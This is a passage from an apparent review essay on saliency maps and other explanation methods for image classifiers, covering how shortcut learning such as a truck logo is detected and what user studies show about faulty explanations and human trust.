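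Such a test is necessary because only some of the other groups SpRAy found reflected a strong shortcut. Some photos of jigsaw puzzles have one of at least three puzzle patterns digitally pasted over them. Adding two of these patterns to photos of other things raised the probability of "jigsaw puzzle" by 0.84 and 0.95 on average, respectively, but the third raised it by only 0.016. The maps also marked a grey border on photos of mountain bikes, but adding that border to other photos had almost no effect on the probability of "mountain bike".

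If the dealer photographs every truck from the same side, the logo is always in about the same place, and SpRAy should group their saliency maps together. It would be less reliable on the street photos, where the logo could be anywhere. Anders and colleagues tried a distance measure that ignores position and rotation, but found the resulting groups much harder to interpret and went back to comparing pixels. Group size is another difficulty, because only 50 of the catalogue cars have the logo, and Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups.

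### Averaging by the name of the region

A logo that moves around is easier to find by name than by position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a second model to divide each photo into named segments, such as "mane" or "watermark". A Segment Attribution Table lists the mean saliency of each segment:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}$$

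where $A$ is the saliency map, $M_i$ is 1 inside segment $i$ and 0 outside it, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the segment. They take the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative scores within a segment cancel out. They then combine the tables of many photos by segment name.

In their test, they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photos and trained networks to tell zebras from horses, varying the share of zebras with a watermark. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebras had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% had one, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed the shortcut later, or not at all.

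The watermark's high rank is weaker evidence than it seems, because relevance propagation can highlight a watermark even for networks that never saw one in training. The improvement in its rank as the watermark became more common is more convincing. Someone also had to list "watermark" among the segments to look for, and a developer who doesn't suspect the logo may not do that.

For a logo confined to one subset, the result also depends on how saliency is averaged. Suppose the truck classifier uses the logo mainly in showrooms. The logo might then have a mean saliency of 8 on the 450 catalogue trucks that carry it and 1 on the 250 street trucks that do, while the load bed has 5 on the 950 trucks where it is visible. If each segment's average covers only the photos that contain it, the logo ranks first, with 5.5 against 5. If photos without the segment count as zero, the load bed ranks first,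 with 4.75 against 3.85. Hinns and Martens offer both kinds of average and warn that counting missing segments can hide rare cases. Separate tables for the two sources would show the contrast directly.

### Shortcut groups

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues compare the tested model with a balanced model and a cue predictor, but they pool the rankings over the whole dataset, so a shortcut that appears in only some photos can disappear in the average. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the comparison separately for each photo.

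The ranked regions are the cells of a grid. The researchers take the tested model's ranking and the cue predictor's ranking and subtract from each the part that a linear fit to the balanced model's ranking explains. The correlation between the two remainders measures how far the tested model resembles the cue predictor in ways that the task does not account for. The cells' contributions to that correlation form a shortcut map, and a similar calculation gives a map of the evidence for the task. The researchers then sort the photos into groups, usually eight, so that photos in the same group have similar pairs of maps.

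In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair on data in which few of the blond people were men. The network misclassified nine of the ten photos most typical of one group. Most of the people in those ten photos were men, and most were blond. Across all five datasets, the groups also helped to find errors in new photos. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test photos and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained substantially more than 20% of the errors.

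The evidence that the shortcut maps mark the right places is mixed. On photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, hiding the cells with the most task evidence lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random cells. Hiding the cells with the most shortcut evidence raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but it slightly widened the gap between the best and worst subgroups, which should shrink if the shortcut were gone. Achara and colleagues caution that hiding parts of a photo also creates unfamiliar images. When they adjusted the network's internal features instead, maps made for each group generally reduced the gap more than a single map for the whole dataset, which is better evidence that the single map loses information.

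For the trucks, the method could separate the catalogue photos with a logo on the door from photos where the classifier uses the load bed. But like the earlier method, it needs labels for the logo, and the grid works best if the vehicles are in similar positions.

### Whether the same explanations recur

Generalizability@K, a measure from *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, applies to named concepts instead of regions. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the model's answer when one erases all the others from its internal representation. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. The researchers collect the photos that a model treats in the same way, for example all the trucks it classifies correctly, and split them at random into two halves. They find the $K$ most frequent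 explanations in each half, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and compute

$$\text{Generalizability@}K = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

If $K$ is 3 and the halves have two explanations in common, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The researchers tried values of $K$ from 1 to 5 and found that the most frequent explanations stayed the same in most cases, for wrong answers as well as right ones. There are thousands of possible explanations, so this consistency is very unlikely to be chance. But it does not make the concepts valid. The same researchers found models that relied on water to recognise ships.

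Random halves have the same weakness as random folds, because a logo that is common in one half will be common in the other. Splitting the trucks by source would show whether the classifier uses the logo only in showrooms, since "logo" would then be a frequent explanation for the catalogue trucks and a rare one for the street trucks. But if the classifier uses the logo everywhere, "logo" will be the most frequent explanation in both groups, and the score will be high. The explanation then correctly describes how the classifier recognises every truck it gets right, even if the classifier is wrong about half of the vehicles on the street.

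## What faulty explanations do to people's trust

A saliency map that accurately highlights the logo could still protect people if it made them trust the truck classifier less. Testing the classifier can't show whether people would react that way.

### Trust in an answer and trust in a system

Trust in a model is warranted if it rises and falls with how well the model will perform. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from Jacovi and colleagues, who require a user's expectations of an AI to match what it can do. Trust is therefore unwarranted if it stays the same when the AI's behaviour or explanations change. Users overtrust an AI when they follow a wrong answer and undertrust it when they reject a right one.

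Trusting one answer is different from trusting the system that gave it. Anyone who accepts the answer "truck" for the catalogue photo is right, because the photo shows a truck, but a developer who concludes from the map that the classifier is ready for the street may be badly wrong. Researchers usually measure trust in answers by how often people follow them, and trust in a system by asking people whether they would use it or giving them a questionnaire.

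Reported trust and actual reliance can move in opposite directions. In a 2023 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then reviewed their guesses with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right half of the time. Half of the participants also got "bogus" explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. This group followed the suggestions less often but reported more trust in the AI. Chance may account for part of this, because only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire and the group with explanations had already guessed better before seeing any suggestions (70% right against 63%). The result is still a reason not to treat questionnaire answers as evidence of what people do.

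### Guessing ages with the wrong map

Many researchers assume that an explanation raises trust when it marks relevant features and lowers trust when it marks irrelevant ones. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* with 1,058 paid online participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants guessed people's ages from photos of their faces, and most of them also saw a neural network's prediction. The network was about as good at the task as people are, beating earlier human guesses on 46.9% of the photos.

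The researchers assigned participants at random to groups of about 83. Three of the groups saw the same network's predictions with different saliency maps:

- The sound maps explained the network that made the predictions. They mostly marked the area around the eyes and lines on the face.
- The spurious maps came from a second network, trained on photos with a planted cue: the older the person, the brighter the background. They often marked the background as well as the face.
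- The random maps had nothing to do with any network, and marked blotches near the edge of the photo.

| Shown with the photo | Average error in years (95% interval) | Change in distance from the prediction, in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | baseline |
| Prediction and sound map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
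| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |

The last column measures trust by comparing how far participants' guesses were from the network's prediction, after adjusting for differences between people and photos. The estimated baseline is 3.7 years, and a positive number means less trust.

People clearly estimated ages better when they saw the network's prediction. Adding a saliency map, whatever the kind, made no significant difference to accuracy or trust. Simple changes to the interface did as well as the sound explanations. The average error was 8.0 years when the interface presented the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, and also when it showed a range of ages instead of a single number. The error was 8.5 years, the same as the network's, when people had to make a guess before seeing the prediction.

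Chu and colleagues suspected that faulty maps might affect people more if they did not know how accurate the network was, so they showed the faulty maps to two more groups without telling them its accuracy. These groups' errors were 8.2 years with spurious maps and 8.0 years with random ones, and their trust was no lower.

After the task, participants answered a single question about whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable. The sound maps scored 5.37 out of 7, the spurious maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71. This order is expected, but even the random maps, which showed blotches at the edge of the photo, scored above the middle of the scale. Because the question combined two judgements, some participants may have found the random maps easy to read but unreasonable.

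Some participants noticed that the explanations were wrong but did not reject the model's answers. One who saw random maps wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted the ages because they sounded mostly correct. Another described the spurious maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". A third considered only the highlighted areas that might matter for age, such as the neck.

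Participants in this experiment were right to trust the network despite the faulty maps, though they couldn't have known it. The maps misrepresented the network, whose predictions were just as good as in the other groups. If the network really had relied on the background, the same level of trust would have been overtrust.

### Leaving race and gender out of an explanation

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) found a far larger effect, using if-then rules instead of images. The researchers deliberately built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Their "domain experts" were 47 law students. In a first survey, the students named race and gender as the features that such a model should most clearly leave out, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates as the most relevant.

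In the main study, 41 participants saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of it, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
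| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

With about ten students per version, the difference between 70% and 88% means little. The jump from 10% to 70% is too large to attribute to chance, especially as the other two versions show the same pattern. As is usually assumed, people here distrusted a model when they saw it use features they objected to, but an explanation can leave those features out.

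All three explanations gave the same answer as the model in at least 97% of cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this fidelity, but an explanation with high fidelity may not show which features the model used. Other facts about a defendant can stand in for race, so a set of rules can reproduce the model's answers without mentioning race. In their simplest proof, two features always take the same value. The model uses one and the explanation uses the other, so their answers agree in every case.

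Suppose, similarly, that a load bed is visible on every truck and on no car, but the classifier follows only the logo. The explanation "it looks for a load bed" would match the classifier's answers on 90% of the catalogue photos but only 50% of the street photos. Someone who checked the match only on the catalogue photos might well accept the explanation.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A closer parallel to the logo is a model that does use a shortcut, shown with a map that points to it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions, each with a chest X-ray, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure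 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

On two cases without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy from the starting level, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
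|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes one of the biases. The model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and the heat maps used as explanations highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

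For the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the interval supports a slightly weaker claim. It rules out a full recovery of the 11.3 points lost, though the explanations could have recovered up to nearly two thirds of them. The explanations may have helped a little with both models, but warranted trust required clinicians to follow the standard model and stop following the biased one.

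A heat map may be a poor way to reveal this shortcut. It colours an area of the X-ray but doesn't show that the model is reading bone density there, or using it to guess the patient's age. In a frontal X-ray the ribs also lie across the lungs, so a coloured patch on the ribs could be mistaken for one on diseased lung. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

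Newer evidence on clinicians is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight is the study of neurosurgeons that Jin and colleagues reanalysed. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM explanations high ratings for trust, but the study was only a survey, and explanations can get high ratings without bringing any benefit.

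### Incorrect explanations in words

Wrong explanations can do harm when they make a specific claim about the picture. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, 2023), 136 people identified bird species with help from an AI, and some of the explanations they saw were deliberately incorrect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among those who were not experts on birds.

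The explanations were in natural language, as Morrison and Spitzer note in a short version of the study. The result may not carry over to saliency maps, because a coloured patch doesn't tell people what to look for the way a sentence about a bird's beak does. In *Imperfections of XAI*, also with 136 participants, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) add that the effect of an explanation's format depends on a person's cognitive style. Baer and colleagues point out that such studies measure the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, so they can't show whether the wrong explanation changed people's trust or their understanding of the AI.

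### How long people look

A faulty explanation can hardly lower people's trust if they barely look at it, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Participants used tables of data to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, then made a final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. The explanations used highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text to show how much each item of data had counted.

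Spillner and colleagues hid an attention test in one explanation, which told people to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it, 87% failed. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers at first suspected careless participants, but those who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took their time. The researchers concede that they hid the test too well. The test was in the easiest task, where everyone's first choice was already right and the AI agreed.

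People took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. The AI's answer for the catalogue truck also matches what people would already think, so few people would study its map for long.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so their trust was partly warranted. But text explanations led almost as many people without experience of AI to switch when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

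The study used tables rather than images, and its participants were paid online volunteers. A doctor with a patient to treat might look longer, but a doctor also has less time per case than someone checking a new model.

### Ignored, persuasive or too small to detect

The null results could mean that people ignore the maps, that any map persuades them, or that the studies were too small to detect a fall in trust.

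The age experiment can fairly be criticised as too small. Chu and colleagues calculated that their groups were large enough to give a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. This is probably optimistic, because each participant made about ten guesses, and guesses by the same person tend to err in the same direction. The estimated gap in trust between the sound and the random maps was 0.9 years, about a quarter of the baseline. An effect of that size would be useful, and the experiment could easily have missed it. The results do make it unlikely that people react so strongly to a map highlighting the wall that they disregard the network's guesses. The *JAMA* study supports this conclusion, since its confidence interval excludes the possibility that explanations fully offset the harm done by a faulty model.

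If any saliency map were enough to persuade people, they would agree more closely with the AI whenever they saw one. The age experiment showed no sign of this. People with faulty maps stayed, if anything, slightly further from the prediction than people with no map. Other studies do provide good evidence of persuasion. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies, lists several in which saliency maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one of them, well-placed maps led people to agree whether the AI was right or wrong.

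People don't always ignore saliency maps, although that explanation fits the age experiment best and the participants' comments support it. Baer and colleagues gave 200 people curves with a highlighted stretch and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The task was artificial, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. The highlighting overlapped with the part the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted the AI less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants evidently used the highlighting, but perhaps only a minority, since Baer and colleagues say that only a subset predicted well above chance even with perfect explanations.

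The studies differ in how much other information people had. The age guessers had a face, a number and their own judgement, so they could ignore the map and still guess. The law students had no individual case to judge and decided from the rules alone, and the people with the curves had only the highlighting. This suggests that explanations influence trust in a system most when someone must decide whether to use it and can't easily check its answers. A developer who approves the truck classifier after looking at a few maps is in that position. However, the experiments also differ in format and participants, and nobody appears to have varied only the amount of other information.

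People's ratings do little to reveal faulty explanations. In the experiment with the curves, ratings correlated with how well people could predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct.

### Where maps helped

Müller's review shows that the null results are common but not universal. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no maps, 55.3% found that the maps helped in at least one condition, 29.8% found that they made things worse and 70.2% found no effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because many studies reported several outcomes. Müller warns against reading much into these shares, since they don't account for the size of the effects.

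How much saliency maps helped people depended most on the task. Maps rarely helped them classify images, whether easy or hard, but helped much more with questions about the AI, most consistently when people were looking for biases. In two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a normal one, a sign of warranted trust. They still didn't reject the biased model completely, and naming a shortcut that nobody has mentioned to them is a harder test. Maps led to more realistic judgements of models with spurious correlations, but not of models trained on wrong labels.

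Saliency maps also helped people learn to distinguish similar categories, such as two kinds of leaf, when used as feedback during training. People learn from the highlighted region, so this training is useful only if the AI is right. In a medical study that Müller cites, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

Müller found that the quality of the maps had surprisingly little effect on how well people performed, though one of the studies behind that conclusion is the age experiment, which had wide intervals. Maps did worse than most other kinds of explanation, such as similar examples from the data. Combining maps with examples worked better than maps alone in every study that tried it, because the examples showed people what the AI had responded to in the highlighted area. For the catalogue truck, a developer would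 learn more from other photos with the same logo, some of them of cars, than from a sharper red patch on the door.

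## Whether people can find a shortcut nobody has told them about

A developer who wants to confirm a suspicion about the logo can choose a truck that has one, check whether the saliency map marks it, and paint over it to see whether the score drops. The developer with the catalogue photos has never thought about the logo, so they have to discover the problem by noticing the logo among everything else the map marks and then doubting that it is good evidence.

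Many experiments that seem to test whether people can discover a shortcut contain a hint. For example, asking "How important was the logo?" directs participants' attention to the logo.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help with discovery comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos of wolves with snow in the background and huskies without it. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

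Their participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The students saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them right. The classifier had mislabelled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted it to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again.

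| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so they discovered it themselves, and the change is large. But no comparison group took a second look without explanations, and some students might have found the snow that way, since 12 had already found it before seeing any. Both of the classifier's mistakes also hinted at the snow, and snow, like Birchfield's white square, looks wrong when an explanation marks it. A logo on the door of a correctly classified truck doesn't look wrong when marked, and there is no mistake to hint at it.

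Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the husky study a very simple scenario with an obvious bias. They also criticise a text experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people chose between two classifiers that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier relied on features such as author names. Its accuracy was higher on posts from the original source (94.0% against the other's 88.6%) but lower on religious websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People who saw explanations from both were good at picking the one that worked better on the websites, but Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that no group chose without explanations.

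Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants, to test whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers. One of its three scenarios repeated the husky-or-wolf task. Saliency maps helped much more in some scenarios than in others. *Sparks of Explainability* adds that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting, which suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, count the experiment among those in which explanations helped people recognise that a model relied on irrelevant features. They add that such studies typically used single features that are easy to isolate.

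### Planted cues in X-rays and dog photos

Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiments around an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They used knee X-rays, hand X-rays showing a child's stage of bone development, and photos of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

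To make sure that a model had learned the shortcut, they computed a spurious score:

$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for an image $x$ without the cue, $x + c$ is that image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If adding the cue to 100 images from other classes makes the model switch to class $j$ on 90 of them, the score is 0.9. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This gives a clean comparison but leaves out models that rely on a cue only some of the time. For example, a truck classifier that switched to "truck" on 40% of car images with the logo added would be neither spurious nor normal.

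They then compared saliency maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. There are three measures:

- Known-cue detection compares the spurious model's map of an image with the cue to an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value means that the method can confirm a suspected shortcut.
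- Cause for concern compares the spurious model's maps with the normal model's maps on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the maps would then alert someone who has only such images.
- The false alarm measure compares the two models' maps on images with the cue. A high value is again bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the cue.

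These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
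| False alarm, compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it. Known-cue detection was 0.47 to 0.76 for knees and 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs. But the normal models' maps marked the tag almost as much. On the dog photos, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model used it. *Feature salience* (2026), the source of the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs, reached a similar result with different methods.

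The blur was much harder to detect. Known-cue detection was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets, so the maps would have been little help even to someone who already suspected the background.

The cause-for-concern scores are the hardest to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of an unknown tag. The scores for guided backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75, fit that conclusion. But the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so their maps of ordinary images did differ between the two models. To tell whether the shortcut caused this difference, one would need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ. An engineer with only one model would have no second set of maps to compare.

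Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One of them, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept chosen by the user. The user collects images that show the concept, such as images with tags, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from other images using the network's internal activity. This gives a direction that represents the concept, and TCAV measures how the class score responds to a small move in that direction. When the researchers tested for the spurious cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

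TCAV can therefore confirm a suspicion about the logo, but somebody has to think of the logo first. A related method called ACE could remove this requirement by cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. In the researchers' test, though, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions, the remaining kind of explanation, rank the training images by how much they affected a prediction. When a model relied on the tag and the test image had it, more of the top-ranked images also had the tag. Someone who happened to pick such a test image might notice the pattern. But more of the top-ranked images also came from the right class, which people could mistake for a sign of a good model.

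### What 200 people recommended

The same researchers then asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Some participants knew which spurious cues might be present, and the others had not been told (the blinded group). All participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told |
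|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues found that participants who had not been told about the spurious cues did not conclusively reject the models that relied on them, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among participants who knew about the cues, only those using TCAV conclusively rejected these models. This is probably because a TCAV chart can show a score labelled "tag", so its users don't have to work out what a coloured patch means.

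The maps still seem to have given blinded people some warning. The median rating for the spurious model was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without one, and the researchers mark all three of these results as statistically significant. Blinded people who saw maps also preferred the normal model to the spurious one. But a rating in the middle of the scale would probably not stop anyone from using the model. Surprisingly, the spurious model's median rating was no lower among people who saw maps and knew about the cues than among blinded people.

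Recommendations also measure discovery only indirectly, since someone can find a shortcut and still recommend the model. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The participants' experience matters too. Only 51 of the 200 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, whereas Ribeiro's students, who did find the snow, were all trained in machine learning.

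### Captions, cats and horses

Before that study, TCAV's developers had tested whether people could use saliency maps to judge the importance of a cue that the experimenters named. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in images with a one-word caption written across them. For one network, the caption always matched the picture. For others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested the networks on images without captions, where only a network that had relied on the picture should do well.

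Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps for two of the networks, one trained with captions that always matched the picture and one trained with random captions. They rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model, from 1 to 10. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident in wrong answers as in right ones. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but for the network trained with matching captions, people thought the caption mattered more than the picture.

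This is a worse result than failing to discover an unknown cue, because the question named the caption. But the experiment can't show whether people misread accurate maps or correctly read maps that were wrong. Judging which of two things matters more is also harder than noticing that the caption matters at all. TCAV's scores matched the tests on images without captions, but people weren't shown those scores, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have done better with TCAV.

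Alqaraawi and colleagues studied what people notice when nobody names a feature for them. Their 64 participants, who all had a technical background, tried to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photo. For each new photo, they saw 12 similar photos with the network's results, including some mistakes. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of those examples.

People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them, a small difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups did badly when the network was wrong. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

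The maps had a much larger effect on what people mentioned. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. In the group that saw maps, 83.9% of the features listed were things a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% in the other group. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may lead people to give less weight to properties that don't belong to particular pixels, such as brightness or contrast.

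This effect could help people find a logo, because a logo is a small object that a map can mark. It could draw attention away from the real shortcut if that shortcut is a blur or a difference in lighting between catalogue and street photos. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that a map can't show that a feature is absent.

### Comparing plain pictures and predictions

Sixt and colleagues asked whether explanations help more than looking at pictures alongside the model's predictions. They created images of two abstract animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies in the training images were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. The shape of the animals' blocks was also correlated with the type of animal. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to its type.

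Participants had to decide whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the model. One group saw a grid of 50 images, sorted by the model's certainty. Another saw counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough to change the model's score. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example images. Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192, after excluding those who misunderstood the task or copied their answers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

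| Shown | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and predictions | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People did far worse with concepts than they would have by guessing. The overall difference between plain pictures and counterfactuals was not statistically significant, but counterfactuals were clearly better for colour, the hardest bias to find with plain pictures. They worked less well for the background, because the altered images also changed it slightly and some people took this as a sign that it mattered.

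The study did not test saliency maps, and its animals are a harder case for them than a logo would be. Colour, shape and leg position all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region can't show which of them the model used, whereas a logo has its own place on the door. Participants also had an important hint because they only had to judge five named attributes. Even with "colour" on the list, four in ten people with plain pictures gave the wrong answer.

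Their written reasons help explain why. Many expected a relevant attribute to have no exceptions, so a blue Stretchy convinced them that colour didn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while those who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with the exceptions. A viewer of the catalogue photos could similarly dismiss the logo after seeing one of the 50 cars with the truck maker's logo, especially if the classifier labelled it correctly.

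Plain pictures are therefore a demanding comparison for any explanation method, and the husky study did not include that comparison. Sixt and colleagues also mention that ordinary users, who had only pictures and the software's results, discovered that Twitter's image cropping favoured white people over people of colour.

### Differences that software can detect

People might miss a shortcut because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because they can't see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier. They trained 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it, and made explanations for all of them. The classifier was trained on the explanations from 140 models to tell which had learned the shortcut. The EDS is its accuracy on the remaining 60 models,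 so a score of 50% means it found no useful information in the explanations.

The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, either flat or three-dimensional. These are the results for saliency maps made with integrated gradients:

| Planted cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, other classes without the cue | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
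| Square in the corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

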